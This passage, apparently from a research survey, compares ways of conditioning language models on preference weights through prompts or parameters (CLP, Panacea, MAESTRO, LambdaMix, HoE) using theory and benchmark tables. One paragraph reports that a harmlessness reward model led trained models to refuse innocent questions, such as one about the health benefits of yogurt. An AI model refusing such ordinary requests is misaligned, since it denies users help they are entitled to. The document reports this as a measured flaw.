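Final-layer CLP cannot make these three choices. Only its last matrix depends on the preference weights, so each possible next token's score changes linearly with the weights, and so does the lead of "I" over "Before". If "I" leads at both ends, it must also lead in the middle. This may be one reason final-layer CLP responded so weakly to the weights, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a bottleneck in what it can represent.

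Two layers are enough to produce the leads in the table. Suppose each layer multiplies a number by 2w₁ − 1. As w₁ goes from 0 to 1, each factor rises in a straight line from −1 to 1, but their product, (2w₁ − 1)², is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. A lead of 3.5 · (2w₁ − 1)² − 1.5 then gives exactly +2, −1.5 and +2. More layers allow more bends, as do the non-linear functions between them. Panacea, LambdaMix and the larger versions of CLP change matrices in many layers, so they are not limited to straight-line behaviour.

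Much of the behaviour they have to learn may be nearly linear in the preference weights. With a KL penalty, the ideal model's log-probability for a complete response is linear in the weights, apart from a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Small changes in a network's parameters also change its outputs almost in proportion. Changing the parameters linearly with the weights is therefore a reasonable first approximation for complete responses. It works less well for individual words, because the value of a word depends on the best reply that can follow it, and that reply may differ as the weights change.

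A hypernetwork with a hidden layer can make a single matrix vary nonlinearly with the preference weights. It could output (2w₁ − 1)² directly, without needing two layers of the language model to produce it. Pareto hypernetworks can do this, but PARM cannot because it uses a single linear layer.

### What a prompt can do to a frozen model

A preference in the prompt affects the rest of the text through attention. At each position, the model compares that position with the earlier ones, gives each a share of its attention, and averages the information stored there in proportion to the shares. A prefix is a set of stored vectors that each attention layer can read in addition to the text. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a prompt acts on the tokens after it exactly as a prefix would, so limits on prefixes also apply to prompts.

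Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived such a limit. If a position gives a share a of its attention to the prefix, the output of the attention layer there becomes

new output = (1 − a) · old output + a · (average of the prefix's vectors)

Suppose 60% of a word's attention goes to one earlier word and 40% to another. If 20% then goes to an added prefix, the shares fall to 48% and 32%, but their ratio is still three to two. No prefix can reverse that ratio in the first attention layer, but changing the layer's parameters can.

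The prefix can shift the output in at most as many independent directions as it has vectors. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) adds that each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, handles only part of the layer's output. If a layer's output has 4,096 numbers split across 32 heads, each head handles 128 of them, so 128 vectors are enough to cover every direction available to a head. By this count, a 20-token preference sentence allows up to 20 directions, compared with Panacea's two per matrix, although the two limits apply to different parts of the calculation.

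Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They trained one to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0%. Another model learned four tasks without being told which one to perform, so it chose among them at random. A prefix for each task brought its accuracy to 90–98%. Prefixes could also combine two skills the model had already learned, but they could not teach it a new one. On a task that required counting repeated numbers, a prefix scored 0%, while a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters reached 92%.

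It is less clear how far these limits extend to large models. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern of the next, though less freely than new parameters can, and they leave large pretrained models to future work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in deep language models. They instead attribute the poor results of prefixes to competition with the input for attention, where lengthening either one leaves less for the other. If the same holds for preference prompts, a short sentence of percentages could lose influence in a long conversation, while preference weights built into the parameters would not.

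### What changes when the model is trained with the prompt

The prompting methods in this field, including MAESTRO and Rewards-in-Context, train the model's parameters together with the prompt format, so they don't meet the main assumption behind the negative results on prompting, which is that the parameters are fixed. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that text prompts of practical length cannot make a transformer with fixed parameters solve every task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) concludes that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by tuning the parameters, which the preference methods do.

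The four-task model is a better comparison for these methods than the sorting model. Training can teach the language model to refuse, to answer in full and to answer carefully, so the prompt only has to select among these skills. Petrov and colleagues prove that, with suitable parameters, one learned embedding before a transformer's input can select any possible table of one-word answers to one-word questions. An ordinary token can select far fewer tables, because it can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. But preference weights don't need many values. In whole percentages, there are 101 settings for two objectives and 5,151 for three.

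The effect of a prompt does not have to be linear in the weights either. "50%" and "80%" are different text, and the model can learn any response to each, so it could easily choose "I" at both ends and "Before" in the middle. However, the design does not guarantee that the behaviour for 50% falls between the behaviours for 20% and 80%, so the model has to learn that order from training.

In an additive layer, a preference adds the same amount to the output whatever the input is, whereas in a multiplicative layer it changes how the layer responds to the input, as W(w) does when it multiplies x. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, show that adding multiplicative layers strictly enlarges the set of functions a network can represent. This result does not by itself favour parameter-level conditioning, because they count both hypernetworks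 and attention as multiplicative, so a prompted transformer already has such interactions between the preference and the question.

Multiplicative designs also have no fixed ranking by expressiveness. Earlier theory ranked gating, which only scales a layer's outputs, as less expressive than hypernetworks that generate all of a layer's weights. *Is Kernel Prediction More Powerful than Gating in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2024) shows that gating combined with ordinary fixed layers can be equivalent to generating the weights.

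Training results suggest that prompting is often limited more by how well the model learns to use the weights than by what a prompt can express. In the 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues, full CLP responded well to the weights after 10,000 training steps, while the prompted model needed 60,000 and still had a narrower range. Prompting gave nearly the same result at every setting with a model of 60 million parameters, but the results spread out much more with 770 million. The prompt could carry the same information in every case, but the smaller or less trained models made little use of it.

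### What Panacea's theorem assumes

The proof that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front assumes that the model can reach the best value of the combined objective for every set of preference weights. This assumption could be read as allowing different trained parameters for each set of weights, but the proof needs a single choice to work for all of them, because Panacea trains one set of parameters for everyone. A theorem about Panacea's capacity would have to show that a rank-2 movement along a straight line is enough for every user, but the proof assumes this.

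In the first-word example, final-layer CLP can learn the right first word for any one set of weights, but no single version is right at all three settings. This shows that the assumption can't be taken for granted, but not that Panacea fails, because Panacea changes many layers. A prompted model that satisfied the same assumptions would recover the front by the same proof, so the theorem is no reason to prefer either route.

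One step of the proof is also wrong, although its conclusion holds. To show that the front never curves inward, Zhong and colleagues mix two models with a coin toss and state that the mixture's score on every objective is exactly the average of the two models' scores. This is true of average rewards but not of the KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning, which depend on the logarithm of the mixture's own probabilities. If one model gives a training response a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average log-probability is −1.20. The mixture gives the response a probability of 0.5, which is a log-probability of −0.69. The mixture does better than the average, so the front still cannot curve inward. For DPO, a coin toss can do worse than the average, but averaging the two models' log-probabilities instead fixes the argument.

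### Where weighted sums miss trade-offs

Whether the model receives its preference through the prompt or the parameters, maximizing the weighted reward never selects results in an inward dip of the front, such as the partial answer that scores 5 and 5. Panacea's theorem rules out such dips by assuming that a model can mix its responses freely, but a real model may not be able to.

A weighted sum can also skip results on a straight front, as in MOC's example of the fisherman. Suppose the full answer (2, 9) and the refusal (9, 1) are the only replies. A model that mixes them can reach any point on the line between their scores, all of them on the front. But at almost every setting, training on the weighted reward alone leads to one end of the line, and a user has no way to ask for a point in between. In this case, Panacea would not recover the entire front even if it met every assumption.

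The KL penalty fills the gap. If the starting model gives each reply a probability of 50%, h is the weight on harmlessness, and β is the strength of the penalty relative to the reward, the ideal model gives the full answer with probability

σ( (8 − 15h) / β )

| Weight on harmlessness | Full answer, β = 1 | Full answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 27% | Under 0.1% |

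As the weight changes, the behaviour shifts gradually with the stronger penalty but abruptly with the weaker one, where a user who moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 goes from nearly all answers to nearly all refusals. A model that shifts this abruptly may still have learned its objective perfectly.

Developers can avoid these limits by changing the objective. The Tchebycheff objective can reach results in a dip in the trade-off curve, and MOC's penalty pulls the rewards towards a mixture that maximizing the weighted reward would miss. Developers can use either one whether they supply the preference weights through the prompt or the parameters.

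### Do reward targets escape these limits?

In principle, prompts can express more trade-offs. Rewards-in-Context trains a model on responses labelled with their own scores, so a partial answer that scores 5 on each of two rewards becomes an example for that target. A user can then ask for those scores directly, even if no weighted sum of the rewards would select that answer. Direction vectors lack this advantage because they rank responses by a weighted sum.

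In practice, two parts of Rewards-in-Context make it harder to get partial answers from the dip in the front. The formulas that convert users' preference weights into targets assume a front that bulges outward, so equal weights become a request for high scores on both objectives. This target is impossible where the front dips, so the model gives a partial answer only if it happens to respond that way. The filter in the online stage would also discard a partial answer that is middling on both objectives, so this stage adds no examples from the dip. To get such answers, an operator would have to set the targets by hand and relax the filter.

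### One shared model or several experts?

In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) argue against sharing one set of parameters across all preferences because different settings compete for them. They claim that a model trained evenly over all weights therefore cannot match a model specialized for one setting, such as (0.5, 0.5). They illustrate this with a diagram rather than a measurement. Wang and colleagues note that, in theory, the best solution may be a set of models that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but they suggest that a single large language model may be flexible enough to approximate the whole set.

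The alternative that Li and colleagues propose, HoE, keeps a collection of experts and mixes those closest to the user's preference. They build it in four steps:

1. They take existing models trained for one objective each, subtract the original model's parameters, and compress each difference into a LoRA adapter.
2. They merge these differences into further adapters for intermediate preferences such as (0.5, 0.5). The merging methods are non-linear. They strengthen changes that help all objectives and suppress those that conflict.
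3. They train routers, small linear layers that look at the text so far and decide how much of each adapter to use. Each router serves one set of preference weights, and the adapters stay frozen.
4. When a user supplies preference weights, HoE picks the nearest experts, as many as there are objectives, and mixes them so that their own weights average to the user's.

For example, suppose there are adapters for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A user at (0.8, 0.2) gets 60% of the first and 40% of the second. A user at (0.2, 0.8) gets 40% of the second and 60% of the third. The parameters now follow two straight lines that meet at (0.5, 0.5), so the middle adapter no longer has to be the average of the other two. Routers allow more freedom because they can change the mixture from one token to the next. In one reply about a friend's heavy make-up, the helpfulness adapter dominated the opening words,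 and the harmlessness and humour adapters had more influence on the rest.

Li and colleagues trained the routers on the Tchebycheff objective. When they used a weighted sum instead, the model often drifted towards the ends of the Pareto front and training became unstable.

On seven pairs of objectives, HoE's front dominated that of Rewarded Soups every time and was better than that of Rewards-in-Context on five. It came close to specialists trained for individual settings, which Li and colleagues treat as the upper limit. They then tested helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on two datasets that none of the methods had trained on, using Llama-3.1-8B. HoE came first in 11 of 14 comparisons. Two of its three losses were on the combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, as in these scores on the HelpSteer2 dataset:

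| Method | Helpfulness alone | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Harmlessness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Rewarded Soups | – | 0.74 | – |
| PARM | 1.38 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| HoE | 2.36 | 0.66 | 1.50 |

HoE was far ahead on each objective alone, where it can rely on a specialist. On both together, it barely improved on the untrained model, and PARM, which shares one adapter across all preferences, did much better. Adding experts hardly helped, as every version of HoE scored between 0.64 and 0.69. But for harmlessness and humour, more experts raised the score from 1.26 to 1.64, and all versions beat PARM's 0.76. Experts for intermediate preferences can be valuable, but they did not resolve the conflict that researchers most often use these methods to address.

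Other evidence counts against the general form of the objection. In one test, Panacea's single model produced a better front than eleven specialists did, so sharing parameters can help as well as hurt. Wang and colleagues' results partly support the objection, but only at the corners of the weight simplex, where single-reward specialists beat CLP. Li and colleagues did not compare HoE with Panacea or CLP, so their results don't show whether HoE can express trade-offs that those methods miss.

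## Which gives better trade-offs in direct comparisons?

Three research teams have trained prompt-level and parameter-level models side by side, and they disagree about which is better. A parameter-level method won in the Conditional Language Policy (CLP) tests in 2024 and the LambdaMix tests in November 2026, while a prompt-level method won in the MAESTRO tests in October 2026. Each team had designed the method that won its tests. The MAESTRO and LambdaMix results are partly consistent, though, because Panacea, a parameter-level method that MAESTRO beat, also lost to prompting in most of the LambdaMix tests.

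### CLP: news summaries with small models

Wang and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles from a dataset called XSum. Most of the models had 220 million parameters and came from T5, a family of open models from Google. The tests used three rewards:

- Factuality is another model's judgement of whether the article supports the summary.
- ROUGE measures how many words the summary shares with a reference summary.
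- Quality comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

Concise summaries tend to score well on factuality, while longer, more descriptive ones tend to score well on ROUGE and quality, so factuality conflicts with both.

The prompted model received its weights as a line of text before the article. Wang and colleagues wrote each weight five times, as in "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4", because they found repetition helped the model attend to the weight. The prompted model and CLP each trained for 30,000 steps with the same algorithm. Rewarded Soups also trained for 30,000 steps in total, divided between its specialist models.

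With two rewards, the prompted model matched full and attention-only CLP in quality, and all three largely dominated Rewarded Soups. But the prompted model's results bunched on a short stretch of the front, while the two CLP models' results spread evenly along it. Wang and colleagues published the fronts as graphs without hypervolumes, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

In one example, an article gave only the surname of a radio presenter, Cash, and also mentioned his colleague Kenny Everett. With 80% of the weight on factuality, full CLP wrote, "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." With 80% on ROUGE, it added the name of a radio station and wrongly called the presenter Kenny Cash (he was Dave Cash). The prompted model wrote the same sentence, with the wrong name, at both settings.

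Full and attention-only CLP behaved similarly at every model size, but the prompted model hardly responded to the weights at the smallest size. In a further test on Reddit posts, using models with 3 billion parameters, full and attention-only CLP largely dominated both the prompted model and Rewarded Soups. That test lasted only 6,000 steps, which may have hurt prompting most, since the smaller prompted models had been slow to respond to the weights.

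Wang and colleagues also combined both routes by adding the preference weights to the prompt of full CLP. This widened the Pareto front slightly for factuality and ROUGE and made little difference for factuality and quality. The prompt seems to have added little information beyond what the parameters already supplied.

These tests scored the models with the same rewards used to train them, so Wang and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then one of Google's leading models, to compare the 770-million-parameter models' summaries of 2,000 articles. Gemini chose the more concise of two summaries when factuality had 80% of the weight, and the better and more comprehensive one when quality did. It judged every pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first summary.

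| Version of CLP | Win rate compared with prompting | Win rate compared with Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 16.5% higher | 9.5% higher |
| Full | 11.6% higher | 4.9% higher |
| Final-layer | About equal | 3.1% lower |

These figures suggest that Gemini would also have chosen Rewarded Soups over the prompted model, although the prompted model had the better front. This is probably because each question concerned only the objective with most of the weight, so a model could win by changing its summaries a lot, even if it balanced the two objectives less well.

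### MAESTRO: conversations with Llama 2

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with Panacea, Rewards-in-Context and two ways of averaging specialist models, Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups. Bone Soups trains each specialist on a mixture of rewards, here 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the averaging to compensate. Every method started from LLaMA-2-7B and used the same training data and LoRA settings.

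The main tests used BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, with small reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness and a classifier for humour. A third test asked for good, faithful summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives averages over five random seeds. Each cell shows the hypervolume first, then the weighted reward averaged over all eleven settings.

| Method | Harmless, helpful | Humorous, helpful | Good summary, faithful |
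|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59; 1.320 | 8.87; 1.505 | 1.48; 0.604 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48; 1.124 | 6.98; 1.232 | 1.47; 0.645 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79; 0.976 | 5.54; 0.995 | 0.92; 0.329 |
| Panacea | 7.72; 0.766 | 4.46; 0.766 | 0.79; 0.670 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60; 0.828 | 4.55; 0.901 | 1.32; 0.331 |

MAESTRO led clearly on both pairs of conversation objectives. Its lead was also large at each method's worst setting. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lowest weighted reward was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.32 for Panacea. Its Pareto front matched or exceeded the one formed by eleven specialist models.

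On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had nearly equal hypervolume, while Panacea had the highest average weighted reward but the lowest hypervolume. Panacea's weighted reward was about 2.5 at its best setting, compared with about 1.9 for MAESTRO, but −0.62 at its worst, the lowest of any method. A very high score on one objective raises the weighted reward at every setting that gives that objective some weight, but it adds little to the hypervolume if the score on the other objective is poor.

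The summary test also provides less evidence about control than the others. Its two reward models agreed on 43.6% of response pairs, near the 50% expected by chance, so improving one score need not lower the other much. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on only 26.1%.

In a further test by Lee and colleagues on Bai and colleagues' data, the harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded refusals of innocent questions, which affected every method. Models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused, for example, a question about the health benefits of yogurt. Another harmlessness model, which Lee and colleagues had kept out of training, penalised these refusals. They therefore regard BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right, as the cleaner test of whether the results hold under other reward models. MAESTRO still had the best front on BeaverTails.

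These results do not show that prompting beats parameter-level conditioning in general. Both methods that average specialists compute their parameters from the preference weights, and both beat Rewards-in-Context, a prompting method, on the two conversation tests. Only MAESTRO beat them, and part of its advantage came from how it chose the preference weights for training, especially for humour and helpfulness. Panacea was the only method tested that changed its parameters with the preference weights during training. Lee and colleagues did not test methods such as LambdaMix and CLP, which train separate adapters or copies of the model together.

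### LambdaMix: recent models and three tasks

Karouzos and Aletras tested exactly that design, on Olmo 3 7B and on three models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- In the safety task, the model answers requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, and two reward models score its helpfulness and harmlessness.
- In the maths task, it solves school problems while obeying two instructions about format, such as using no commas or at most 40 words. The scores are the share of correct answers and the share of instructions obeyed.
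- In the rewriting task, it rewrites a comment to hide a personal detail, such as the writer's age or occupation, while keeping as much of the wording as possible.

The prompted model used Wang and colleagues' prompting method but was trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as LambdaMix. The table gives hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a task. HoE routes between experts, here two specialists and a merged version of them.

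| Task and model | LambdaMix | HoE | Prompting | Panacea | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 | 0.7844 | 0.4402 | 0.3733 | 0.3669 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 0.7913 | 0.7580 | 0.7466 | 0.6328 | 0.6204 |
| Safety, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.7602 | 0.7760 | 0.6906 | 0.6850 |
| Safety, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8547 | 0.7657 | 0.7962 | 0.7070 | 0.6972 |
| Maths, Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5581 | 0.4039 | 0.1549 | 0.1169 |
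| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | 0.5812 | 0.5335 | 0.5423 | 0.4896 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8099 | 0.6862 | 0.5217 | 0.4833 | 0.4657 |
| Maths, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | 0.8233 | 0.5722 | 0.4968 | 0.4788 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | 0.4293 | 0.3318 | 0.3947 | 0.3421 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | 0.3681 | 0.3529 | 0.3679 | 0.3414 |

LambdaMix beat prompting in all ten comparisons, and the difference in control was larger still. On the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had a helpfulness span of 1.931 and a harmlessness span of 1.982, compared with 0.300 and 0.379 for the prompted model. Raising an objective's weight lowered that objective's score once across LambdaMix's eleven settings and five times across the prompted model's.

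LambdaMix's results were better as well as more varied. With 40% of the weight on helpfulness, it scored 5.501 for helpfulness and 8.622 for harmlessness. The other methods' highest scores at any setting were 5.439 for helpfulness and 8.488 for harmlessness, each from a different method.

On the maths task, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B with LambdaMix rose from 47% to 95% as the weight on correctness increased, while the share of instructions it followed fell from 98% to 75%. The prompted model's accuracy changed by only 7 percentage points, or 22 of the 300 problems.

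As models grew, prompting came closer to LambdaMix in one respect, the harmlessness span on the safety task. The prompted model's span rose from 0.15 with 4 billion parameters to 0.38 with 9 billion and 1.21 with 27 billion, compared with 1.68 for LambdaMix at that size. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that larger models make better use of a preference in the prompt. Prompting showed no such progress on the maths task.

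The rewriting results deserve less weight because the test had only 111 comments, so a single comment changes one of the two scores by 0.009. On that score, the prompted 9-billion-parameter model's whole range was equivalent to one comment, and Panacea's to two. LambdaMix did better on this task without its step of standardising each reward, reaching hypervolumes of 0.4378 and 0.4552 on the two models, the highest of any method.

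### The Olmo exception

HoE beat LambdaMix on Olmo in both tasks. Its range on Olmo was also wider, with a helpfulness span of 6.11 versus 3.74. HoE combines separately trained specialists, which may help on a model that starts out as weak as Olmo did. It needs three stages of training, compared with one for LambdaMix.

However, the safety figures for Olmo are inconsistent. Karouzos and Aletras trained five specialists with standardised rewards, and used the two from the ends of the range for HoE and for averaging. The five specialists' helpfulness scores differed by at most 0.53. Yet averaging the two end specialists gave a span of 2.95 without any reversals, so those two must have differed by 2.95. The two figures cannot both be right if the same specialists were used in the same way. HoE's safety result on Olmo depends on those specialists, so it is less certain than the other figures.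 HoE also led in the maths results for Olmo, which don't have this problem.

### Does LambdaMix beat specialists?

On the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix at equal weights with ten specialists, trained at five settings with two versions of the algorithm. LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, beating all ten specialists on both measures. The specialist trained for equal weights with standardised rewards scored 5.040 and 7.747.

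This is surprising, because each specialist was trained only on a single balance. But LambdaMix had two rank-8 adapters and each specialist had one, so a fairer comparison is with the version of LambdaMix that Karouzos and Aletras trained with equal weights throughout, which is in effect a specialist with two adapters.

| Version, safety task, Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span |
|---|---|---|
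| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.93 |
| Mixture and reward weights both fixed | 0.8203 | 0.12 |
| Only the mixture varies in training | 0.8144 | 0.12 |
| Only the reward weights vary in training | 0.7960 | 0.14 |
| Prompted model, one adapter | 0.7760 | 0.30 |
| Five specialists, standardised rewards | 0.7409 | 0.45 |

The version with everything fixed had a much higher hypervolume than the five ordinary specialists together. Its eleven results lie so close together that the one at equal weights must cover an area of at least 0.80 by itself, compared with 0.787 for LambdaMix's result at equal weights. So a specialist trained for equal weights with the same adapters does slightly better there than LambdaMix, whose advantage is that it covers all the other balances too. Wang and colleagues similarly found that specialists beat CLP at the corners of the weight simplex.

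Part of LambdaMix's lead over prompting must come from something other than better conditioning. In the same table, LambdaMix is ahead of prompting by 0.0975, and the version with everything fixed is ahead by 0.0443, nearly half as much, even though it never learned to follow preference weights. One obvious candidate is the second adapter, which doubles the number of trained parameters. Another is the way LambdaMix sets the adapters' starting values.

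Extra parameters alone do not explain the difference in span, because the versions with two adapters but incomplete conditioning had even narrower spans than the prompted model. The pattern was the same on the maths task, where LambdaMix's accuracy span was 0.287, compared with 0.050 when training varied only the mixture and 0.017 when it varied only the reward weights.

### Why Panacea did poorly in both studies

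Panacea's hypervolume was lower than prompting's on the safety task with all four models, and on the maths task with three of the four. It was higher on maths with Qwen3-4B, by 0.009, and on the small rewriting test with both models. The MAESTRO and LambdaMix results are compatible because prompting can beat Panacea while jointly trained adapters beat prompting, as happened on the safety task.

However, these results do not show that Panacea's design is poor, because neither team ran the original implementation. Lee and colleagues had no code that worked in their setting, so they wrote their own version. They took reasonable care, trying three learning rates and choosing the best on separate validation data. Their Panacea still fell behind Rewarded Soups on both conversation tests, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found Panacea far ahead. Zhong and colleagues probably weakened Rewarded Soups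 by the way they averaged their specialists, which may explain some of this reversal.

Karouzos and Aletras also used their own implementation, which barely learned. On the safety task, its hypervolume was at most 0.013 above the untrained model's, and its helpfulness span was at most 0.21.

Their settings suggest a reason. The standard learning rate in their experiments starts at 0.000001 and decays over 500 updates. The optimiser usually moves a number by no more than the learning rate in one update, so a number can move by only about 0.00025 in the whole run. This affects the two designs very differently:

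- In Panacea, the strength of each component is a single number that starts at zero. It multiplies two columns whose entries are typically about 0.02.
- In LambdaMix, the matrix B starts at zero, but each component has thousands of entries in B that can all move by 0.00025. They multiply entries of A that are typically about 0.2.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the largest change one component can make is about 500 times smaller in Panacea than in LambdaMix, assuming the same scaling constant. These are rough upper limits, but the difference is consistent with how little Panacea moved. A higher learning rate might have given a very different result.

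### Why prompting did well for MAESTRO and badly against LambdaMix

On the safety task with the three Qwen models, the two studies even agree on the order of the methods they share. Prompting had a higher hypervolume than a plain average of two specialists, which in turn was ahead of Panacea. With the two larger models, prompting came second only to LambdaMix. The studies differ most in how widely the prompted model's behaviour varied. MAESTRO produced a wide front with an older model of 7 billion parameters, while the prompted Qwen models mostly moved very little. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

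| | MAESTRO's tests | LambdaMix's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text that states the preference | An English sentence, instructions and a description of each objective | One line with a label and a decimal for each objective |
| Adapter of the prompted model | Rank 64 | Rank 8 |
| Algorithm | PPO, with four passes over each batch | GRPO, with one update per batch |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
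| Preference weights in training | Concentrated where the model does worst | Not adapted to the model |

The wording of the prompts put the prompted Qwen models at a disadvantage. Karouzos and Aletras added a line after the question with labels such as "pku_helpfulness" and, for the maths task, "ifeval_constraint". The second label referred to using no commas, but nothing in its name indicates that. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because MAESTRO remained steerable even without its instructions and descriptions.

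The amount of learning probably matters more. Both studies generated roughly 30,000 responses per run, but MAESTRO's learning rate was ten times as high, it used each batch four times, and its adapter had eight times the rank. These settings allow a much larger change to the model. Wang and colleagues saw prompted models respond to the weights only late in training, so training of the prompted Qwen models may have stopped too early. If so, the LambdaMix tests show that separate adapters learn to follow preference weights sooner than a prompted model does, which is an advantage, but they don't show how well a prompted model would follow them after more training.

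LambdaMix and the prompted model it beat both used GRPO, so the choice between PPO and GRPO cannot explain LambdaMix's lead. That choice could still explain part of the difference between the two studies. So could MAESTRO's choice of training weights, although for harmlessness and helpfulness MAESTRO kept most of its range even with a fixed distribution of weights.

Nobody has yet compared MAESTRO with LambdaMix directly. A fair test would start both from the same model, give both the same total adapter rank, use MAESTRO's fuller wording, and tune the learning rate separately for each.

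### Conditioning on risk

A further comparison, in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses models trained to follow a risk level instead of preference weights. There is only one reward, and the risk level q, between 0 and 1, determines which responses count. At q = 0.1, training improves the average reward of the worst 10% of responses to each prompt. At q = 1, it improves the average over all responses. An operator could choose a low q for medical advice and a higher one for creative writing.

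For the prompt-level version, Liu and colleagues wrote the risk level into the text. For the parameter-level version they used

θ(q) = θ_ref + m₁(q)Δ₁ + m₂(q)Δ₂ + … + m₅(q)Δ₅

where θ_ref stands for the original values of the chosen parameters and Δ₁ to Δ₅ are five learned changes to them. A small network turns q into the proportions m₁ to m₅. It is a hypernetwork whose output is just five numbers. Liu and colleagues did not use q itself as a mixing proportion because its effect on the best behaviour is far from linear, especially when q is small.

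The parameter-level versions changed either the attention layers or the final layer, and all versions, including the prompted one, were trained at five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The tasks were avoiding harmful answers, avoiding toxic text and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Overall, the parameter-level versions did better than the prompted one. Changing the attention layers was only slightly better than changing the final layer, whereas in CLP's tests it was much better.

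This agrees with the CLP and LambdaMix results, but it adds little to them. The comparison used Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million parameters, and prompting had already collapsed at that size in Wang and colleagues' tests. The task on harmful answers also needs hardly any steering. Models trained only for q = 0.1, with an earlier method for a fixed risk level, came within 0.1 of models trained separately for q = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where the untrained model scored more than 10 points lower:

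| Risk level in the test | Model trained for q = 0.1 | Model trained for that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.48 | 8.58 |
| 0.4 | 8.68 | 8.73 |
| 0.6 | 9.06 | 9.10 |
| 0.8 | 9.14 | 9.21 |

A model could therefore ignore the risk level and still do almost as well as possible on this task. The film reviews are a better test of control, because the model trained for q = 0.1 scored 0.79 at q = 0.8, compared with 0.91 for the model trained for q = 0.8.

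## How does each handle weight combinations it was not trained on?

A request can differ from a model's training in four ways:

- The preference weights lie between settings that the model saw in training.
- They lie in a region that training covered only rarely.
- The request lies outside the range that training covered.
- The objective is new, or a new reward model measures an old one.

Rewarded Soups trains each specialist on a single objective, so it trains only at the corners of the weight simplex, and every other weight combination lies between them.

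### When the best answer appears only in between

In the earlier example from Wang and colleagues, answer C scores 0.75 on both rewards and is the best answer at equal weights, but one specialist always gives A (1 and 0) and the other always gives B (0 and 1).

Averaging the two specialists' output probabilities gives A half the time, B half the time and C never, for an average reward of 0.5. Averaging their logits multiplies the probabilities instead, so that each answer's probability is proportional to

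p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two specialists. C has a probability of 0 under both, so the product is 0 whatever the weights are.

A KL penalty helps in principle because it leaves each specialist with a small probability of giving C. The figures below are for a starting model that gives all three answers equally often and a penalty a tenth as strong as the reward. In the last two rows, each specialist gives its worst answer 1% of the time instead of almost never.

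| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect specialist for the first reward | 92.4% | 0.004% | 7.6% |
| Equal mixture of two perfect specialists | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| Slightly imperfect specialist for the first reward | 91.5% | 1% | 7.5% |
| Equal mixture of two such specialists | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The imperfect specialist is nearly as good as the perfect one at its own task, but the mixture is now mostly wrong instead of mostly right.

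Wang and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of damage. The mixture's loss is at most the specialists' own shortfall multiplied by a factor. This factor grows with the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two specialists give to the same answer, and as the smallest probability that either gives to any answer shrinks. In the table's example, the largest ratio for perfect specialists is about 22,000, and the factor is at least in the hundreds of thousands. A language model gives almost every possible response a minute probability, so the factor would be far larger. The theorem therefore shows when mixing is risky, but it can't be used to predict how much quality a real mixture loses.

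The theorem covers only averaged logits, but Rewarded Soups, which averages parameters, also missed C. Conditional Language Policy (CLP) found C by training at intermediate weights. Prompted models can be trained this way too, so the example supports training on mixed weights but doesn't favor either prompting or parameter conditioning. In a test with three rewards and 13 weight settings, full CLP likewise beat Rewarded Soups at the mixed settings but not at the corners, where one reward has all the weight.

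### Weights between the training settings

He et al. tested MOC on weights between its eleven training settings, which are 0.1 apart. They drew four random sets of weights in whole percentages and compared MOC with Rewards-in-Context on each set. The table gives the hypervolumes.

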